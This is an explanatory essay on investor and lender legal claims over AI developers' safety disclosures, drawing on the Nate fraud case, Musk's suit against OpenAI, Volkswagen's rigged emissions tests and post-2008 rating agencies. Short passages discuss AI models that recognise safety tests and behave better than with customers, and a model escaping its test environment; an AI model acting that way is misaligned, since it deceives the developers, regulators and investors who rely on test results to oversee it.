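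AI developers will soon produce many more such records. The RAISE Act requires them to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours and to submit confidential summaries of catastrophic risk assessments, normally every three months. Shareholders can cite a system card from the start of a case, but they would normally see a confidential report only if a judge let the case proceed or the report leaked. A new Connecticut law could matter even more for scienter, because it requires large developers to give their officers and directors quarterly summaries of employees' anonymous reports of catastrophic risk. Muilenburg benefited from the lack of detailed allegations about what information had reached him, and executives who receive these summaries will have a harder time using that defence.

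One view is that this will lead developers to make vaguer statements. Pao and colleagues, partners at the law firm Cooley, advise companies to check their investor statements for words such as "all" and "every", and to prefer plain language to technical terms. They draw on the same Michigan case, in which Cruise's phrase "fully driverless" was not actionable but "Level 4", a term with a published engineering definition, was. A developer that follows this advice will tell investors that it "takes safety seriously" and leave out the figures, which lowers its risk of liability under the rulings on puffery, price impact and silence.

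The opposing view is that the new laws make it harder for developers to be vague and safer for them to be candid. A developer that must describe its tests in a public report gains little by being vague elsewhere, and it cannot easily be accused of hiding a risk it has clearly disclosed. SB 53 exempts honest and reasonable statements, so California is unlikely to penalise a developer for publishing an uncertain result in good faith. Courts have also tried not to punish companies for fixing problems. The Boeing shareholders argued that the rush to change MCAS after the first crash proved that executives knew it was dangerous. The *Memorandum Opinion and Order* refused to draw that inference, because companies might otherwise put off repairs. But courts often admit internal reports on what went wrong even when they exclude evidence of the repair itself.

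The most likely result is that disclosures will be exact where a law prescribes their content and vague almost everywhere else. Safety frameworks are the most vulnerable to vagueness because developers write their own rules. A company worried about lawsuits could replace "fewer than 1 in 20" with "an acceptably low rate", and without [mandatory audits], outsiders could not easily tell whether it had kept to the new rule. But the RAISE Act requires a large developer to publish any material change to its framework within 30 days and give its reasons, so investors would at least see that the number had been removed.

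## Nate and OpenAI: funders of private companies

Investors who buy a developer's shares privately have no Section 11 claim. They can bring claims under the federal ban on fraud, state law or their own contracts.

Rule 10b-5 covers private sales as well as public ones, but the investor has to prove scienter and its own reliance on the false statement. A common-law fraud claim under state law requires much the same proof. Under some state securities statutes, buyers have to prove less. In California, someone who buys shares directly from a company can sue over a material false statement without proving reliance, and the company then has to prove that it took reasonable care and did not know the statement was false. A contract claim is the simplest. If a company promised in the purchase agreement that something was true and it wasn't, it broke the contract, regardless of what its managers believed.

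### What Nate told its investors

Albert Saniger founded Nate in 2018 to build a shopping app that would complete purchases on any retailer's website. According to the SEC's *Complaint* (2025), he told investors that AI did this without human help. In February 2020 an employee of a venture fund asked him for Nate's "failure rate today in terms of when a human needs to get involved". Saniger answered that the automation succeeded 93% to 97% of the time, and more than 99% of the time on the sites that mattered most to Nate's target customers. In fact, contract workers, mostly in the Philippines, were entering virtually every order by hand. The fund invested $4 million about five weeks later, a few days after another fund had invested the same amount.

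Nate sold about $34 million more of its shares in a second round, which closed in June 2021. That month an employee told Saniger in a chat message that the automation rate was "essentially zero". Saniger also sold $3 million of his own shares to one of the new investors.

The first fund had tried the app before investing, and its test purchase went through. The SEC alleges that Saniger kept engineers on standby during demonstrations to make sure test purchases succeeded, and gave them a "VIP" list of potential investors whose later orders workers should process quickly. He also allegedly told the engineers working on automation not to discuss the state of the AI with other staff. Nate automated a significant share of orders from the autumn of 2021, but with simple bots that could handle only websites they had been trained on.

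In June 2022 the news site The Information cast doubt on Nate's claims. Its sources said Nate handled between 60% and 100% of its orders manually in 2021, according to Engadget's *Tech founder charged with fraud for 'AI'*. Nate could not raise another round and closed in January 2023. Its investors lost nearly all of the more than $42 million they had put in.

In April 2025 the SEC sued Saniger under Rule 10b-5 and Section 17(a), and federal prosecutors in New York charged him with securities and wire fraud. He pleaded not guilty and was released on a $250,000 bond. *The First Real Test* (2026), by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, described this as the first case over AI claims to head for trial instead of a settlement. In June 2026 both cases were still at an early stage, partly because the SEC had to serve its complaint on Saniger in Spain. The court had set a first conference in the civil case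 for 26 June and one in the criminal case for 5 November. No ruling on the charges is known as of early December.

Nate's investors would have risked missing the deadline to sue if they had waited for the SEC to act. A private claim under Rule 10b-5 expires two years after the investor discovers the facts, or should have discovered them. If the June 2022 article started that period, the two years ended ten months before the SEC filed its complaint.

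### Why a rate is easier to prove than "adequate"

Saniger's figure described something Nate could count, so the SEC can compare it with the order records. The SEC can also use the engineers' regular updates to show what Saniger knew. The fund would also have had little trouble proving reliance, since it asked the question in writing and invested soon after getting the answer.

Saniger gave the figure for "the automation piece only" and assumed a user base that represented the whole world, so he could still argue that he was estimating how the software would perform under those conditions. But the fund had asked about the failure rate "today", when there was hardly any working automation to measure.

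"Our safeguards are adequate" is much harder to prove false. Suppose that in a developer's own tests, its safeguards blocked 93% of requests for help with cyberattacks. One engineer might think that was enough and another might think it was reckless, and neither would be lying. The statement is an opinion, so under *Omnicare* an investor would have to show more than that it was wrong. If the developer had said its safeguards blocked 99%, the investor would have a case much like the one against Saniger. An investor who hears the word "adequate" should ask the developer to state in writing what the rate was, how it was measured, and on which version of the model.

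Nate's product looked better in demonstrations than in ordinary use, as a model with evaluation awareness can look better in tests. Saniger's alleged instructions to his engineers are evidence of intent. But a model that behaves well because it recognises a test may mislead its developer too, and then nobody at the company has the scienter that a fraud claim needs. The investor would have to show that the developer knew the results were unreliable and presented them as sound.

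### Exaggerated claims and the shareholder suits

Exaggerated claims about AI are usually called *AI washing*. In March 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid the SEC $225,000 and $175,000 respectively to settle charges that they had advertised AI they did not have. Kubient, an advertising company run by Paul Roberts, claimed in its IPO documents that its software prevented about 300% more advertising fraud than competing products, but the company had analysed no actual data. Roberts pleaded guilty in a parallel criminal case and was sentenced to a year and a day in prison, according to Quinn Emanuel. None of these cases concerned whether the AI was dangerous.

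Shah, Riper and Nasta, in *Trends in AI-Related Securities Class Actions Through 2025*, counted 51 securities class actions with AI-related allegations between 2020 and 2025. There were 16 in 2025, about 8% of all securities class actions filed that year. In most of the 51 suits (33), shareholders alleged AI washing. In 18 they alleged that the company had hidden risks or limits of its AI, and in six that an algorithm had failed. Some suits fall into more than one group.

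Shah and colleagues did not count suits about safety separately. The closest category is the six suits over failed algorithms, but one of those is about a lender's model that mispriced loans. At least four of the 51 suits are about physical safety. Shareholders sued Tesla and General Motors over self-driving cars, TuSimple over self-driving trucks, and Evolv over a security scanner that missed some weapons. None of the suits that Shah and colleagues describe is about a frontier developer's tests of its models.

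Companies have done well in court so far. Judges threw out at least part of the case in all nine rulings on motions to dismiss between 2023 and mid-2025, according to an analysis in the legal publication Law360 that Shah and colleagues cite. Companies usually argued that their statements were puffery or forecasts. Many of the dismissals let shareholders try again with more detail, and the figures do not show how many suits ended for good. In the General Motors case over Cruise, the court let shareholders pursue the allegation that the company had understated how much human oversight its cars needed. The SEC makes a similar allegation about Nate.

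Eight of the suits had settled by January 2026, for a median of about $4.1 million, compared with nearly $13 million for all securities class actions. TuSimple paid by far the most, $189 million. Its shareholders had accused it of overstating the safety of its trucks, one of which swerved across an Arizona motorway and hit a barrier in 2022. This is only one settlement, but it suggests that investors can recover large sums over a company's safety statements when an accident has exposed the problem.

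These figures mostly cover listed companies. The investors in a private company are usually few enough to sue individually, and many of their disputes end in arbitration or a confidential settlement, so nobody knows how often they complain about safety.

### Musk's suit over OpenAI's mission

Elon Musk helped found OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015 and gave it $38 million through intermediaries, according to International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest*. He left the board in 2018. The next year OpenAI set up a for-profit subsidiary, which took $1 billion from Microsoft. In 2024 Musk sued, accusing OpenAI and its leaders of abandoning the purpose he had given the money for. He could not sue under Rule 10b-5 because he had received no shares for the money.

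Musk and his company xAI brought 26 claims, including fraud, breach of contract and breach of charitable trust (misusing money given for a charitable purpose). Early on, he asked the court to stop OpenAI from abandoning its mission as a "safety-first charitable organization" (quoted in a court filing by OpenAI, 2026). But safety was never the core of his legal case. He said he had donated on the condition that OpenAI stay a nonprofit and make its technology open source, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*. OpenAI's founding certificate contained a looser promise, that its technology would benefit the public and be open source "when applicable", and neither set of terms would have required safety testing.

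In March 2025, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to block OpenAI's restructuring. Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity* reports that she called it "a toss-up" whether a charitable trust existed. She also dismissed about half the claims before the two sides exchanged evidence.

In its motion to end the case without a trial, OpenAI (2025) raised four main defences:

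- Musk had no right to sue over the money. He had given it to charitable funds and a sponsor, which took legal control of it and later passed it on to OpenAI.
- The gifts were for OpenAI's general purposes and carried no binding restrictions.
- His co-founders had not misled him, and he had not relied on what they told him.
- He had sued too late.

Gonzalez Rogers rejected the motion in January 2026 and sent the claims of fraud, breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment to trial, according to MLex's *OpenAI, Microsoft fail to scuttle Musk's US claims over for-profit conversion* (2026). Musk dropped the fraud claims days before the trial to "streamline" the case, Fortune (2026) reported. The fraud claims most resembled an investor's and would have required him to prove reliance. Evidence that he had considered turning OpenAI into a for-profit company himself would have made that awkward.

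On 18 May, after a three-week trial, the jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. It did not decide whether OpenAI had broken its promises, according to the Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). The verdict was advisory, but the judge adopted it. Musk had three years to sue for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment, and he filed the federal suit in August 2024. He said he had understood the full extent of the change only in 2023. OpenAI answered that he should have known much earlier. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had sent him the draft press release about the for-profit subsidiary in March 2019.

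Musk promised to appeal, but he would normally have to wait until the court had resolved his remaining claims, which mainly concern competition. He asked the judge to issue an early final judgment on the part he had lost, but she had not issued one by 10 August, according to Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*. In July she appointed a mediator to try to settle everything still open.

The time limit would be just as awkward for an investor who relied on a promise about safety. Developers tend to change their safety policies in stages, as Anthropic has done with its Responsible Scaling Policy. Each revision may look too minor to justify suing a company whose value is rising, and the time limit may have passed by the time the overall change is obvious.

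OpenAI's later investors protected themselves by contract. Those who put in $6.6 billion in October 2024 reportedly won the right to ask for their money back if OpenAI did not complete its move to a for-profit structure within two years. They would only have to show that OpenAI had missed the deadline, not that anyone had lied. An investor could negotiate a similar right to ask for its money back if a developer failed to meet a safety condition.

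### What an investor can ask for

A *warranty* is a statement of fact in the contract that the company guarantees to be true. If it is false, the company owes damages even if it made an honest mistake. Suppose an investor pays $1 billion for 1% of a developer that would have been worth $97 billion, not $100 billion, had the truth been known. The investor overpaid by $30 million and can claim that amount. Companies often limit how much they can owe and for how long, and often add the words "to the company's knowledge". An investor should resist those words in a safety warranty, because they bring back the dispute over what the managers knew.

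*Information rights* oblige the company to keep sending the investor information after the sale. This is usually financial accounts, but an investor could also ask for test results, risk reports and outside reviews. A developer may refuse to give detailed results to investors such as Google and Amazon, which build competing models, and results on weapons risks may be too dangerous to circulate. Receiving the information can also create legal difficulties for the investor. If a report reveals a problem, the time limit for suing may start to run, and the investor may have to avoid trading the shares until the problem is public.

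A *board seat* gives an investor's representative a vote, but directors owe their duties to the company and cannot freely pass on what they learn. An *observer* attends meetings without a vote, and the company can usually ask observers to leave during confidential discussions. Microsoft had an observer at OpenAI for some months before giving up the seat in July 2024. Both directors and observers can still receive inaccurate information. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director, said in 2024 that Altman had on several occasions given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes.

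An *incident notice* clause requires the developer to tell investors about certain events within a fixed time. Deciding which events count is difficult because a model's failures range from a rude answer to an escape from its test environment. One practical solution is to use a legal definition, with the developer promising to tell investors whenever it reports a serious safety incident to a state under a law such as New York's RAISE Act. This would add little work for the developer, but investors would not hear about incidents below the legal threshold.

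Investment contracts are usually confidential, so outsiders don't know whether any frontier developer has agreed to safety terms like these. Only large investors are likely to get them. A developer with more willing investors than it needs can choose those who ask for less.

### A narrow warranty about testing

A warranty that a developer's models are "safe" would be nearly useless, because the two sides would argue for years about what the word meant. A developer is more likely to sign something like this invented example, and a court could enforce it more easily:

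> Between 1 January 2026 and the date of this agreement, the Company gave no customer access to any version of a Covered Model before completing every test in Schedule 4 on that version and recording the results in writing.

The contract would list the covered models and define a new version as any change to a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Some cases are then easy to decide:

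| What happened | Breach? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Customers got the model on 3 March, and it passed its last test on 5 March | Yes | The order of events matters, even though the model passed |
| A software fault marked an unfinished test as complete, and everyone believed the record | Yes | A warranty does not depend on what anyone knew |
| The developer retrained a tested model to be more polite and released it without new tests | Yes | The weights changed, so this was a new version |
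| The model failed a test, and the developer recorded the result and released it anyway | No | The developer promised to test, not to withhold models that fail |
| The model recognised the tests and behaved better than usual | No | The developer completed the tests and recorded what it saw |
| Staff used an untested model inside the company | No | No customer had access |

The failed test in the fourth row would worry most investors more than the two-day delay in the first. They could address it with a second warranty stating that the developer has shown them every result that exceeded a limit in its safety framework. The problem in the fifth row is harder to fix because the developer may not know about it.

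Another weakness is that the investor could prove a breach and recover almost nothing in damages, because a two-day delay in testing a harmless model probably did not change the company's value. Some investors may therefore prefer a right to sell their shares back at the original price if the developer skipped a test on a major model. That right would be worth little after a disaster, when the developer might have no money left to buy the shares.

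### How non-reliance clauses defeat fraud claims

Even an investor with good evidence of a lie may have given up the claim by signing a *non-reliance clause*. This clause states that the buyer has not relied on anything the seller said outside the contract, including in pitch decks, emails, meetings and system cards. Suppose the fund that asked Saniger about Nate's failure rate had signed one, and the purchase agreement did not mention automation. Saniger could then argue that the fund had confirmed in writing that it did not rely on the 93% to 97% figure.

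Delaware, where most large US startups are incorporated, generally enforces these clauses between experienced parties. The leading case is *ABRY Partners* (2006), about the $500 million sale of a publishing company. The court reasoned that if a buyer promises it hasn't relied on statements outside the contract and later claims it did, it is asking to be excused for its own false statement. But the court also held that sellers cannot protect themselves from liability for deliberate lies in the contract itself, so it refused to apply the agreement's $20 million cap on the seller's liability if the seller had known that the contract's warranties were false. Later Delaware decisions require the buyer itself to disclaim reliance, so a seller's statement that it makes no other promises is not enough.

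Critics of this approach object that it lets a company lie to investors as long as it keeps the lie out of the contract. California law is closer to their view, and a state statute voids contracts that excuse people from their own fraud. The law is less settled under Rule 10b-5, because Congress barred investors from waiving their securities-law rights in advance. In *AES v. Dow* (2003), a federal appeals court held that a non-reliance clause does not automatically defeat a 10b-5 claim but is strong evidence that relying on the statement was unreasonable. Other appeals courts have treated the clause as close to conclusive. The clause does not stop the SEC or prosecutors, who need not prove that any investor relied on the lie.

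An investor can avoid the problem by putting the statements it cares about into the contract. It could attach the developer's system card and the answers to its written questions, and have the developer warrant the factual claims in them. If the developer refuses to warrant a test result it has just presented in a meeting, that refusal is useful for the investor to know about before paying.

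## Volkswagen's bonds: lenders who relied on rigged tests

Lenders do not share in a company's success, so they mostly want to know what could stop it from repaying them. The US institutions that bought Volkswagen's bonds in 2014 and 2015 did not know that its diesel cars passed emissions tests by detecting when they were being tested. Their attempts to recover money show how little protection lenders have when they rely on a borrower's test results in a private offering.

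### The cars and the bond sales

US regulators measured exhaust gases while a car ran on a treadmill. Volkswagen's engine software recognised the treadmill and cut emissions of nitrogen oxides to legal levels. On the road it switched off the emissions controls, and the cars emitted nearly 40 times the legal limit. In its March 2019 complaint, the SEC said that 11 million cars worldwide, including more than 580,000 in the United States, had this software, known as a *defeat device*.

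In March 2014, researchers from West Virginia University told a conference in San Diego that they had measured three diesel cars on the road and found two far above emissions limits. They did not name the makes, but Volkswagen employees in the audience knew which cars had failed. By May, the SEC alleged, senior managers had received memos explaining that the company could not fix the cars and that regulators would look for a defeat device. Volkswagen put its potential liability at more than $20 billion.

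On 23 May 2014 Volkswagen sold $3.5 billion of bonds to US institutions. It sold another $2 billion in November and $2.8 billion the following May. A finance subsidiary with no employees issued the bonds, and the German parent guaranteed repayment. In August 2015 a Volkswagen employee confessed to regulators without permission, and on 18 September the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publicly accused the company. Within four days some of the bonds had lost more than 7% of their face value.

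### What Volkswagen told the banks

Volkswagen's staff began each offering memorandum, the private equivalent of a prospectus, with the text of an earlier one and sent each section to the responsible department to update. According to the SEC, the lawyer who approved the passage on recalls already knew about the road tests and the official investigations. Assistants to the chief executive, Martin Winterkorn, approved the statement that lower emissions were the company's top research priority.

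The banks that sold the bonds sent Volkswagen questions before each sale and again on the day of issue. When they asked about quality problems that might lead to recalls, Volkswagen told them about airbags, fuses, tailgates and rear axles, but not diesel engines. When they asked about investigations, it said it might "from time to time" be involved in official proceedings. It gave Russia's competition authority as an example and did not mention the EPA. It also assured them that "responsible internal departments" had found no material environmental problems.

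According to the SEC, the banks asked Volkswagen the right questions and got false answers, as Drexel did in BarChris. A road test by an independent laboratory would have contradicted those answers, but the banks had less reason to commission one because Section 11 does not apply to private offerings.

Volkswagen also promised the banks in writing that it had complied with all environmental, health and safety laws. That was untrue regardless of what its managers knew. But investors who bought bonds from the banks could not normally sue for breach of this promise, because Volkswagen had made it to the banks and not to them.

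In *Litigation*, a note to its 2021 accounts, Volkswagen maintained that board members did not learn of the software until the summer of 2015, and that the staff who prepared the 2014 accounts had expected a fairly cheap repair. Volkswagen's supervisory board found that Winterkorn had been negligent, and he agreed to pay the company €11.2 million. By the time the SEC sued, the scandal had cost Volkswagen more than $30 billion.

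### What buyers of private bonds can claim

Volkswagen used Rule 144A, which lets banks resell unregistered securities to large institutions, generally those with at least $100 million invested in securities.

Section 12(a)(2) of the Securities Act generally does not help buyers in Rule 144A offerings, who also have no Section 11 claim. It lets buyers recover their money from a seller who used a false prospectus, without proving scienter or reliance, unless the seller shows that it took reasonable care. But in *Gustafson v. Alloyd* (1995) the Supreme Court restricted it to public offerings. The owners of Alloyd, a packaging company, had sold nearly all its shares to private investors, who then found that earnings were lower than the sellers had estimated. The investors argued that the sale contract was a "prospectus", since the statute defines the word to include any written communication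 that offers a security for sale. Four justices agreed, but the other five held that Congress meant documents that sellers distribute to the public. Lower courts have generally held that Rule 144A memoranda fall outside that definition, even when hundreds of institutions receive them.

Bond buyers can still sue under Rule 10b-5 or state law. They can also enforce the bond contract, but it mainly obliges the borrower to pay, and Volkswagen paid. If a borrower later exchanges private bonds for registered ones, as some agree to do, it must file a registration statement, which Section 11 covers.

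### Who read the memorandum?

Boston's public pension fund filed the first proposed class action for bondholders in June 2016, Insurance Journal (2016) reported. A retirement fund for Puerto Rico's government employees later led the case before Judge Charles Breyer in San Francisco.

In July 2017 Breyer ruled that the buyers could not reasonably have relied on statements outside the offering memorandum, according to *S&C Wins Dismissal of Putative Securities-Fraud Class Action Against Volkswagen* (2018), a notice by Volkswagen's lawyers, Sullivan & Cromwell. The ruling removed Volkswagen's advertising and public statements from the case. A lender to an AI developer could face the same problem if it relied on claims in a system card that the developer did not repeat in the offering memorandum.

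Breyer dismissed the suit in March 2018 because the fund had not alleged that anyone acting for it had "actually read the Memorandum", as Courthouse News quoted him. The fund added more detail, and Breyer let the case continue in September. He left open how the other buyers could prove reliance, according to A&O Shearman's *Northern District Of California Finds Scienter And Individual Reliance Adequately Pleaded* (2018).

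A class action needs a way to prove reliance for all its members at once. The presumption in *Basic* did not help people who bought the bonds when they were issued, because new bonds do not yet have a market price. Breyer (2018) noted in *In re Volkswagen "Clean Diesel"* that the bonds traded between institutions afterwards, so later buyers could at least show that a market existed.

The fund therefore turned to an older presumption from *Affiliated Ute* (1972). In that case, two bank employees bought shares from members of a Native American tribe without telling them that the shares sold for more elsewhere. The Supreme Court held that when a case is mainly about silence, investors need only show that the hidden facts were material. Otherwise they would have to prove how they would have reacted to something they were never told, which is hard to do.

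The fund argued that its case, too, was about silence, because every false statement in the memorandum came from concealing the defeat device. Breyer accepted this, and Volkswagen appealed. In June 2021 the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, reversed his decision. The fund had also complained at length about things Volkswagen did say, such as that its cars had lower emissions and complied with the law. Investors can prove that they relied on a written statement by showing that they read and acted on it. Any lie also hides the truth, so if concealment were enough, the presumption would apply to almost every fraud.

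*Macquarie* has since made this harder for bondholders, who must now identify a statement that the borrower's silence made misleading. The more their case depends on such statements, the less likely a court in the Ninth Circuit is to presume reliance. Most of the large AI laboratories are headquartered in that circuit.

Sullivan & Cromwell's *PRGE&J Ret. Sys. Admin. v. Volkswagen* (2021) welcomed the ruling because it would make class actions harder to bring. The effect depends on how much an investor holds. A fund with $100 million of bonds that fell by 7% lost $7 million, enough to justify its own lawsuit if an analyst kept notes on the memorandum. A fund with $1 million of the same bonds lost $70,000 and would probably not sue.

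### How the cases ended

No settlement or final judgment in the bondholders' suit is publicly known. In March 2022 Volkswagen described the SEC's case in its annual report but did not mention the bondholders', so their suit had probably ended or become too small to matter. Investors who held US-traded receipts for Volkswagen shares settled for $48 million in 2019, according to *In re Volkswagen AG Securities Litigation*, a page by BLB&G, the law firm that represented them.

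The SEC did not have to prove that anyone relied on the memorandum. In August 2020 Breyer dismissed its claims over securities backed by car loans and leases, because the Justice Department had already settled them. Business Insurance's *Judge narrows SEC suit against VW over diesel emissions* reports that he also dismissed some of the claims about accounts and recalls, but let the SEC pursue its allegation that Winterkorn had known the accounts were false. The finance subsidiary settled in April 2024 without admitting or denying the allegations. It agreed to give up $34.35 million and pay $14.4 million in interest, and the SEC dropped its claims against the parent company and Winterkorn (SEC, 2024). As a result, no court in the SEC's case decided what Winterkorn had known.

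The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Final Judgment as to Volkswagen Group of America Finance, LLC* (2024) lets the SEC propose a plan to distribute the money to affected investors. Even if they received all of it, they would get about $5.90 for every $1,000 of bonds. The SEC originally accused Volkswagen of saving hundreds of millions of dollars in interest on these bonds and on its asset-backed securities.

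Volkswagen's main answer was that its sophisticated investors "were not harmed", since it had paid all interest and principal on time (quoted in The Truth About Cars' *More Legal Trouble for Volkswagen, Former CEO*, 2019). The law firm Davis Polk also thought it notable that the SEC had sued over debt that was still being paid (*Regulators Join in Event-Driven Securities Litigation*, 2019). But investors who sold in September 2015 lost money, and those who kept their bonds had lent at an interest rate too low for the risk, even though they were repaid. Investors eventually became willing to lend to Volkswagen again, and its US finance subsidiary raised $3 billion in May 2022, according to Volkswagen's *Group Management Report*.

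### How AI developers borrow

AI developers borrow in several ways, and each leaves the lender exposed to a different part of the business. Some of the best-known deals date from before 2026:

| Type of debt | Example | What the lender depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Bank credit line | OpenAI arranged $4 billion in 2024, and Anthropic $2.5 billion in 2025 | The developer's cash |
| Convertible notes, which the holder can exchange for shares | Amazon committed $8 billion to Anthropic in 2023 and 2024 | Repayment, or the value of the shares |
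| Secured bonds and loans | xAI raised $5 billion in 2025, some of it reportedly at 12.5% | The developer's cash, then the pledged assets |
| Chip lease | Investors planned a $20 billion vehicle in 2025, with up to $12.5 billion of debt, to buy Nvidia processors and rent them to xAI | Rent, then the resale value of the chips |
| Data-centre bonds | A joint venture of Meta and the investment firm Blue Owl raised about $27 billion in 2025 | Meta's rent, and its partial guarantee of the site's value |

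Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases, which total $895.4 billion in its prospectus, are far larger than any of these. Most are not loans, but if Anthropic failed, suppliers and landlords would compete with lenders for its remaining money.

No frontier developer's debt contract is known to list a safety incident, a regulatory shutdown or a delayed release as grounds for lenders to demand repayment. Most of these contracts are confidential, so some may include such terms. Lenders without them must rely on general clauses.

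In a *representation*, the borrower states a fact, for instance that no investigation threatens its business. A borrower with a credit line usually repeats its representations each time it draws money. If one is false, the bank can refuse to lend more and can often demand early repayment. A *compliance covenant* is a promise to obey the law, usually with an exception for minor breaches. A *material adverse change* clause protects the lender against serious damage to the business. Such clauses are rare in bonds but common in bank loans, where they often only stop further lending.

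These clauses would protect lenders better in a shutdown than in the other two events. If a regulator ordered a developer to withdraw its main model because the developer had broken a safety law, lenders could probably invoke the compliance covenant. An agent's escape from its test environment might break no law and cost the company nothing. A delayed release would normally breach none of these clauses, though lost revenue could push the developer's cash or earnings below a minimum set in its loan agreement.

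Courts demand a lot before they accept that a change is material and adverse. Most of the case law comes from mergers. In *Akorn v. Fresenius* (2018), a Delaware court let a buyer abandon its purchase of a drug maker whose test data were unreliable. The judge estimated that fixing the regulatory problems would cost about 21% of the company's value. The same share of a developer worth $1.4 trillion would be $294 billion. Courts apply no fixed percentage, and a lender cares more about cash than about share value. But a bank that wrongly calls in a loan can owe damages, so it would probably wait for a disaster before calling one in.

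Lenders could ask for a safety covenant requiring the developer to follow its safety framework and report incidents. But if every breach let them demand repayment, they might bankrupt a developer just when it needed money to repair its safeguards, and the developer would have a reason to hide problems. A higher interest rate would be a milder penalty. The Italian power company Enel had to pay an extra 0.25 percentage points of interest on some of its bonds after it missed a 2023 target for carbon emissions. That works because Enel can measure its emissions. A developer could accept such a penalty for releasing a model before finishing specified tests, but hardly for making a model "less safe", because that is much harder to measure.

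### What a hidden danger costs a lender

Suppose a developer sells a one-year bond at par, which means that the lender pays its face value of $100. If all goes well, the lender gets back $100 plus the coupon, which is the bond's interest. If a safety incident closes the business, the lender gets no coupon and recovers $30 from the sale of used chips. A government bond pays 4%. To do as well on average, the lender needs a coupon *c* that satisfies this equation, where *p* is the chance of such an incident:

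(1 − p) × (100 + c) + p × 30 = 104

| Chance of a ruinous incident in the year | Yield the lender needs | Extra over the government bond |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4.00% | none |
| 1% | 4.75% | 0.75 points |
| 2% | 5.51% | 1.51 points |
| 5% | 7.89% | 3.89 points |
| 10% | 12.22% | 8.22 points |

Real lenders would want a higher return, because they dislike uncertainty and one incident could hurt several AI borrowers at once. They also face ordinary business risks, so the 12.5% interest that xAI reportedly paid does not show what its lenders thought about safety.

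Suppose the developer's tests persuade lenders that the chance of an incident is 1% when it is 5%. The lenders accept 4.75% interest instead of 7.89%, which saves the developer about $31 million a year on a $1 billion loan. If no incident happens, the developer can say, as Volkswagen did, that it paid everyone in full, even though the lenders carried five times the risk they had agreed to.

Longer bonds lose more value when the truth comes out, because their owners receive the low coupon for longer. If the same 5% chance applies every year, a bond with one year left falls to about $97, and one with five years left falls to about $88. Volkswagen's longest bonds also fell the most.

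Shareholders may prefer the risk. Rushing a release might, for example, raise the chance of a ruinous incident from 1% to 5% but make the company's shares worth $140 instead of $120 if nothing goes wrong. The average value of the shares would then rise from $118.80 to $133, while the average payment on the 4.75% bond would fall from $104 to about $101. Holders of convertible notes are in between, since they can exchange their notes for shares if the share price rises.

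This gives lenders a reason to favor caution, but a limited one. They can lose no more than they lent, so harm to outsiders doesn't affect them unless the developer has to pay for it. A company that leases chips to the developer may worry even less, because it can rent them to another developer unless the incident reduces demand for AI chips everywhere.

### Cars and models that recognise a test

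A model that can tell when it is being tested could mislead lenders much as Volkswagen's cars did. It might refuse dangerous requests in a test but comply with them when they come from customers. The developer would then publish a good result that was weak evidence of how the model behaves in ordinary use.

The main difference is intent. Volkswagen's engineers wrote software to recognise the test treadmill. A model can pick up a similar ability in training without anyone intending it, and the developer may not notice. If engineers deliberately trained a model to spot safety tests and behave well in them, a lender's fraud case would closely resemble the one against Volkswagen. The lender could also argue fraud if the developer merely discovered the behaviour and then published the test results without mentioning it.

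If nobody at the developer knew, the lender would have to rely on its contract. The contract would need to include a representation about how the model behaves with customers, and a developer might well refuse to give one.

The cars were also easier to check than AI models are. The law set a limit for nitrogen oxides, and researchers with portable equipment could measure them on the road. The European Union began to require road tests for new car models in 2017. Nobody has an equally simple measure of whether an AI model is dangerous, and its worst behaviour may be too rare to show up in a sample of ordinary use. A developer can still compare how often its AI model refuses certain requests in tests and in customers' conversations. A lender could ask for both figures before setting the interest rate.

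## Credit rating agencies after 2008

A credit rating is a grade, usually from AAA down to D, for how likely a borrower is to repay. Lenders use ratings because they cannot examine every borrower themselves, and investors in AI developers might want safety grades for the same reason. Before 2008, the three largest agencies, Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch, gave their top grade to thousands of mortgage securities that later failed. Investors and governments spent the next decade trying to hold the agencies liable for those ratings.

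### How the top grades failed

Banks bundled home loans and sold the income from them in slices. Holders of the senior slice were paid first, so they lost money only if a great many of the loans defaulted. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up, reported in 2011 that Moody's had given triple-A ratings to nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities between 2000 and 2007. Moody's later downgraded 83% of those it had rated triple-A in 2006. S&P also underestimated the risk of CDOs, which are bundles made from slices of other bundles. The statistician Nate Silver reported in *The Signal and the Noise* (2012) that S&P had put the chance of an AAA-rated CDO defaulting within five years at 0.12%, and that about 28% of them did.

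The banks that issued the securities chose the agency and paid for the rating. A bank that disliked one agency's rating could hire another, so a strict agency lost fees.

The agencies' models also depended on how often loans would default together. Nobody had good data on this, and most of the available data came from years of rising house prices. Suppose a slice loses money only if four loans all default, and each has a 10% chance of doing so. The slice loses money once in 10,000 times if the defaults are unrelated, but once in ten if a fall in house prices makes all four default together. According to the commission, Moody's had no model designed for subprime loans until late 2006, by which time it had rated nearly 19,000 subprime securities.

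Many buyers had little choice about using the ratings. US regulators had been writing them into rules for brokers, insurers and money-market funds since the 1970s, and many pension funds had similar rules of their own. A fund that may buy only highly rated notes needs the rating whether or not it trusts the agency.

### Getting past the opinion defence

Two principles had long protected the agencies, according to Barclay Damon's *Rating the Raters* (2009). One is that a rating published to everyone is speech on a matter of public concern, so the First Amendment protects it unless the agency acted with *actual malice*, that is, knew the rating was false or recklessly ignored whether it was. The other is that a rating is an opinion, not a guarantee, whoever receives it. In 1999 an appeals court rejected a Colorado school district's suit over Moody's "negative outlook" for its bonds, partly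 because the phrase was too vague to prove false.

Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank and other investors got past the agencies' First Amendment defence in 2009. They had bought notes from Cheyne, a company that borrowed cheaply to invest in mortgage securities and other assets and collapsed in 2007. PLANSPONSOR reported that the agencies allegedly earned more than three times their normal fee, but only if they gave the desired ratings. Judge Shira Scheindlin of the federal trial court in New York held that the First Amendment gives less protection to ratings that go only to a select group of investors. She added that investors can challenge a rating if the agency did not genuinely and reasonably believe it, or if it had no basis in fact.

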